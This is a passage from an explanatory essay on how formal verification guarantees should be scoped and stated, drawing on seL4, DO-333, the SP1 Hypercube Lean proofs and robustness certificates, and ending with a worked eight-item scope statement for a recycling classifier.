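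A proof can also bypass the kernel openly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting a few lines in place of a proof that took Anthropic 13 million lines to formalise. Those lines use a function that extracts part of a text. For one absurd input, the function gave an empty result in Lean's logic but returned the whole text when compiled. A command that accepts the output of compiled programs made it possible to derive a contradiction from this mismatch. The kernel was not at fault. Listing the result's axioms in Lean would have revealed an extra one, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

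## Rules for stating what a guarantee covers

Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but no tool can list every assumption behind a guarantee about a working product. People have to write those assumptions down, and since 2009 researchers, regulators and users of proof assistants have worked out rules for doing so.

### Publishing the assumptions

Klein and colleagues (2009) listed their assumptions in the introduction to the paper announcing the proof of the seL4 microkernel, and wrote that "we prove everything else". The list originally included the compiler, but for some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. In the current list, the seL4 developers also admit a weak spot. They prove that the kernel meets certain conditions under which its memory behaves normally, but they have no proof that they thought of every condition, and they write that "you have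 to trust us" on that point.

The list of assumptions lets anyone who wants to trust the kernel examine a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The prover also helps keep the list complete. As a developer explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, the main proof starts from every point at which a program can enter the kernel. The proof fails if any function called from there has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption, but there is no such check for assumptions about hardware.

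A stated limit can tell people where to look for problems. In 2012 seL4's developers finished a proof that the kernel keeps information from leaking between programs. They warned that a processor might have registers the kernel never reads. If the kernel failed to clear them when it switched programs, two programs could use them to communicate, and the proof might still hold. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Anna Lyons found such a channel within a month, on the type of processor the proof was about.

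In 2022 Andronick warned seL4's users against several false inferences. One is that anyone who downloads seL4 has a verified kernel, although only some configurations have proofs. Another is that a system built on a verified configuration is itself verified, although that depends on how engineers design and set up the system.

### Assumptions that somebody must justify

seL4's developers publish their assumptions by choice, but aviation regulators can insist on it. Companies that write airliner software usually get approval by following a standard called DO-178, and its 2011 version has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the draft in 2010. A company that wants to replace tests with proofs must show that its notation is precise and its method sound. It must also describe and justify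 every assumption, such as the range of the data or the behaviour of the computer. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report the same principle for the published version, and give the range of values from a sensor as an example. Under a rule like this, the Ariane 5 team would have had to justify its assumption about horizontal bias for the new rocket's trajectory.

Under the draft, someone must also review whether each formal requirement faithfully represents the one in ordinary language. Engineers must still do some testing, and they must show that what they proved about the source code still holds after compilation. They must also look for missing requirements, since no proof can reveal a requirement that nobody wrote.

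Proof was still worthwhile despite these demands. Airbus replaced some of its tests with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus engineers verified every assumption and still spent less effort overall than testing would have taken. One of their co-authors worked for Airbus, so this isn't an independent finding.

### Saying what an attacker can do

Security proofs also need an assumption about the attacker, called a *threat model*. In machine learning, the threat model usually specifies how far an attacker may change an input and by which measure of distance, as Cohen and colleagues did for randomised smoothing. Murray and van Oorschot point out the temptation to assume a weaker attacker in order to make a proof succeed.

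Cullen and colleagues, who doubt that certificates make a model secure, want researchers to tie each one to a threat model, a size of change and a kind of data. They also ask for context, because a certified radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart ordinary images are. In one dataset all the images might lie within that distance of each other, while in another no two might be that close. Developers choosing between methods need to know how much time and memory each one takes, but Cullen and colleagues find that papers rarely compare this.

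### Counting what was proved

A claim can be exaggerated even when its assumptions are published alongside it. SP1 Hypercube is a *zkVM*, a system that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, which others can check without rerunning the program. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean "to verify the correctness of the entire core". The core consisted of 62 instructions from RISC-V, an open standard for processors. The following May, Gunton (2026) reported that 51 of the 62 had complete and correct proofs, in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's site.

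| Instructions | Claimed | Proved | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and related instructions | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem left out a case the standard allows |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, and one instruction had no theorem |

The contradictory theorem came from a copying error. It assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1, so Lean accepted it as vacuously true. The instruction was fine, and a proper proof was easy once someone corrected the mistake. Four of the six unfinished proofs also used the wrong specification. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one.

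The case missing from the theorem contained a real bug. The JALR instruction adds two numbers to get the address of the next instruction, then sets the last binary digit to 0. If the sum is 1,001, the program should continue at 1,000. SP1 left out the second step, so it kept 1,001 and crashed while producing its proof. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by four, so it didn't apply to 1,001. RISC-V's standard tests exposed the bug. It could stop SP1 from working but couldn't make it accept a false result. Succinct soon fixed it.

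Gunton credits the announcement with listing important assumptions, including that the separately proved parts work together. But the announcement used "correctness" in a narrower sense. The theorems were meant to show that any step SP1 accepts is correct, not that SP1 accepts every correct step, and the JALR bug made SP1 reject correct steps. The people who had commissioned or written the proofs read too much into them, partly because they hadn't noticed their own errors.

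Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system, since readers struggle to combine dozens of small ones. Developers should also name the exact versions of the product and the standard, which the SP1 proofs did not fully do, and rerun the proofs whenever the relevant code changes. A newcomer and an AI should review the claims before the developers announce anything. An AI agent found the contradictory theorem and the wrong specifications after a researcher asked it to list every theorem's goal and assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable.

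Kobeissi drew similar conclusions from the libcrux vulnerabilities and recommended systematic documentation, automatic proof runs and a clear account of scope. Such practices are feasible in industry. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) describes how proofs about widely used encryption software became part of busy engineering teams' ordinary work. Bhargavan of Cryspen, which develops libcrux, agrees that precision matters. He wrote of learning to resist "simplifying things too much" for a larger audience, and said that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation that week.

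### A statistic that rewards weak proofs

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, argues in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, on the blog microkerneldude, that the ratio of lines of proof to lines of code is meaningless. Researchers often use this ratio to compare projects. One recent paper gave 20 for seL4 and between 5 and 15 for five other systems, which would suggest that verification has become much more efficient.

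Heiser's example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If someone proves only that the output is in order and has the right length, a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If the proof also shows that every number in the output occurs in the input, the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The proof must also show that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input. The code is the same in all three cases, but the proof gets longer, so the most complete proof has the worst ratio of proof to code.

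seL4's specification has 4,900 lines, while those of the other five systems have between 600 and 3,500. Heiser cites a 2015 study which found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the property, so a property twice as long needs about four times as much proof. The study covered only proofs that people wrote with a proof assistant. Heiser also has an interest in the matter, since seL4 does worst on the ratio, but the sorting example doesn't depend on that. It applies equally to a boast that 90% of a program is verified, which leaves out what anyone proved about that 90%.

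### Fixing the statement in advance

Lean users can keep a claim from changing during work on its proof by having someone other than the prover write a *challenge file*, which contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. A tool such as comparator then checks that the finished proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) argued for preparing such files for many open problems because AI systems and people outside mathematics were increasingly offering Lean proofs.

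A correct challenge file would have exposed the contradictory SP1 theorem, because the theorem's stray assumption would not have matched the file. A file that described the load instructions wrongly would not have helped, and Rute warns that challenge files can contain mistakes. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that Lean statements of well-known conjectures are easier to check. An ordinary referee will find it much harder to confirm that a lemma in a new paper means the same as its Lean version. Most theorems about products are more like the lemma, because few people have studied their statements.

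### What readers understand

All these rules assume that a clearer statement will leave readers with a more accurate belief. The evidence for this is thin.

Murray and van Oorschot describe lists of assumptions as "fine print". In February 2018, a Google search found over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although a page explaining the proofs' limits was the second result for "seL4 proofs". The count is a weak measure of misunderstanding, since it would include a page that denied seL4 was unhackable. Murray and van Oorschot also write that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean safe from all attacks. That is plausible, but they present it as an argument, not a survey finding.

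Experts can also struggle to tell what a guarantee covers, though the evidence here is anecdotal. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. In the discussion Rute started, Elliot Glazer described serious mathematicians who were unsure when Lean had certified a proof, and Boris Alexeev said he had unknowingly posted proofs that relied on Lean's compiler.

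Cullen and colleagues call for research on how people interpret robustness certificates. The closest existing research may be on *differential privacy*, a method of adding noise to data or statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Like a robustness certificate, it comes with a theorem that few members of the public could read. Cullen and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2022, as examples of research on how people's expectations of privacy shape their habits and how explaining the method can increase their confidence. An explanation that increased confidence without improving understanding would make overreading worse.

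Few participants in Google's study understood the browser padlock, and the laypeople in Peters and colleagues' study read findings too broadly when the findings lacked words like "some". Both results suggest stating a claim's limit in the claim itself. These are the better measurements, but neither study tested a statement about a proof.

### A scope statement in eight items

The rules above and the failures in earlier sections suggest that a *scope statement*, a plain account of what a guarantee covers, should include eight things. The theorem supplies the object, property, input set and model assumptions. The writer should add the share of the system covered, the trusted base, who checks the assumptions when the system is in use, and what happens when they fail.

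Suppose a company sells a machine that photographs recycling on a conveyor belt, recognises each item and blows it into the right bin with a jet of air. The company advertises that "our sorting camera is certifiably robust". The claim rests on randomised smoothing, in which the classifier takes a vote among noisy copies of each picture. With invented figures, the full statement might read:

| Item | Statement |
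|---|---|
| Object | Version 2.3 of the smoothed classifier, with noise σ = 0.5. The guarantee does not cover the network inside it when used alone. |
| Property | The classifier's preferred class for a certified picture stays the same. That class may be wrong. |
| Input set | All changes to a certified picture of 64 × 64 pixels with an ℓ2 size below 0.5. Of 2,000 test pictures from one plant, 1,400 (70%) were certified and correctly classified, 60 (3%) were certified but wrong, and 540 (27%) had no certificate. |
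| Model assumptions | The noise is random and Gaussian, and rounding errors are too small to matter. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The 70% applies elsewhere only if the pictures there resemble the test pictures. |
| Share of the system covered | One stage of six. Of 400 missorted items that the plant traced last year, 90 were the classifier's mistakes. The other 310 came from overlapping items, blocked air jets and other faults. |
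| Trusted base | The certification program, its random number generator, the machine-learning library and the graphics processor. Nobody has verified any of them. |
| Who checks the assumptions in use | The shift supervisor photographs a grey card every morning. The manufacturer tests 200 new pictures from the plant every month. |
| What happens when they fail | If the card looks more than one step too bright or too dark, or the monthly figure falls below 65%, the plant stops relying on the claim. Staff sort by hand until someone has found the cause. |

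The radius of 0.5 is much smaller than it sounds. Each picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values, each on a scale of 255 steps. Making all of them one step brighter is a change of √12,288/255, or 0.43, which the certificate covers, but making them two steps brighter is a change of 0.87, which is outside the radius. A smear on the lens could easily exceed the limit.

The row on the share of the system may matter most to a buyer. Even a perfect classifier would have prevented only 90 of the 400 errors, and the certificate covers only mistakes caused by tiny changes to a picture. A plant manager might sensibly spend the money on the air jets instead.

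The company could write in an advertisement: "In tests at one plant, our classifier was right on 70% of pictures and provably kept its answer under very small changes to them. The proof does not cover dirt, poor lighting or the rest of the machine."

### Objections to longer claims

One objection is that nobody reads long caveats. The seL4 figures support this objection, and a table with eight rows won't reach someone who sees only a headline. The short version above should do better because a reader can't easily repeat the claim without the 70%, though nobody has tested that wording. The full table is useful to engineers, auditors and journalists, who can check the short version against it. A short qualification can also point readers to a longer one. Heiser calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)" in *seL4*, which at least tells readers there are assumptions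 to look up.

A second objection is that if one company advertises 70% at one plant and its rival just writes "certified", the rival may win the sale. Murray and van Oorschot note that some buyers may choose a verified product mainly to protect themselves from blame, whether or not they believe in the proof. Such a buyer has little reason to ask for details. This is a serious problem, and voluntary rules probably can't solve it. DO-333 has more force because regulators can refuse approval to a company that doesn't justify its assumptions. Large customers could apply similar pressure by requiring all bidders to fill in the same eight items.

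A guarantee can also be stated too cautiously. Klein explained that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that people looking for attacks can concentrate on what remains. A statement that listed only exclusions would hide that achievement. "We proved 51 of 62 instructions" is still an impressive claim, and engineers can learn from it which 11 to test. In fairness, people who rely on testing should make similar statements. Murray and van Oorschot point out that confidence in a fuzzed program also rests on an assumption, which is that the program never reaches a state in use that the fuzzer missed. That assumption is almost certainly false for any sizeable program, yet few people would ask the developers to print it beside their results.

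The law can penalize omissions, though usually only afterwards. In both the European Union and the United States, an advertisement can be unlawfully misleading even if every statement in it is true, when the overall impression deceives ordinary buyers, so a valid theorem would not necessarily protect the camera company. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Zoom of misleading users by advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to their meetings. Zoom settled and agreed not to misrepresent its security practices. But an allegedly false product description, as in that case, is easier to judge than a true theorem with its conditions left out. The VIPER lawsuit might have shown how a court would interpret the word "proof", but it ended without a hearing.
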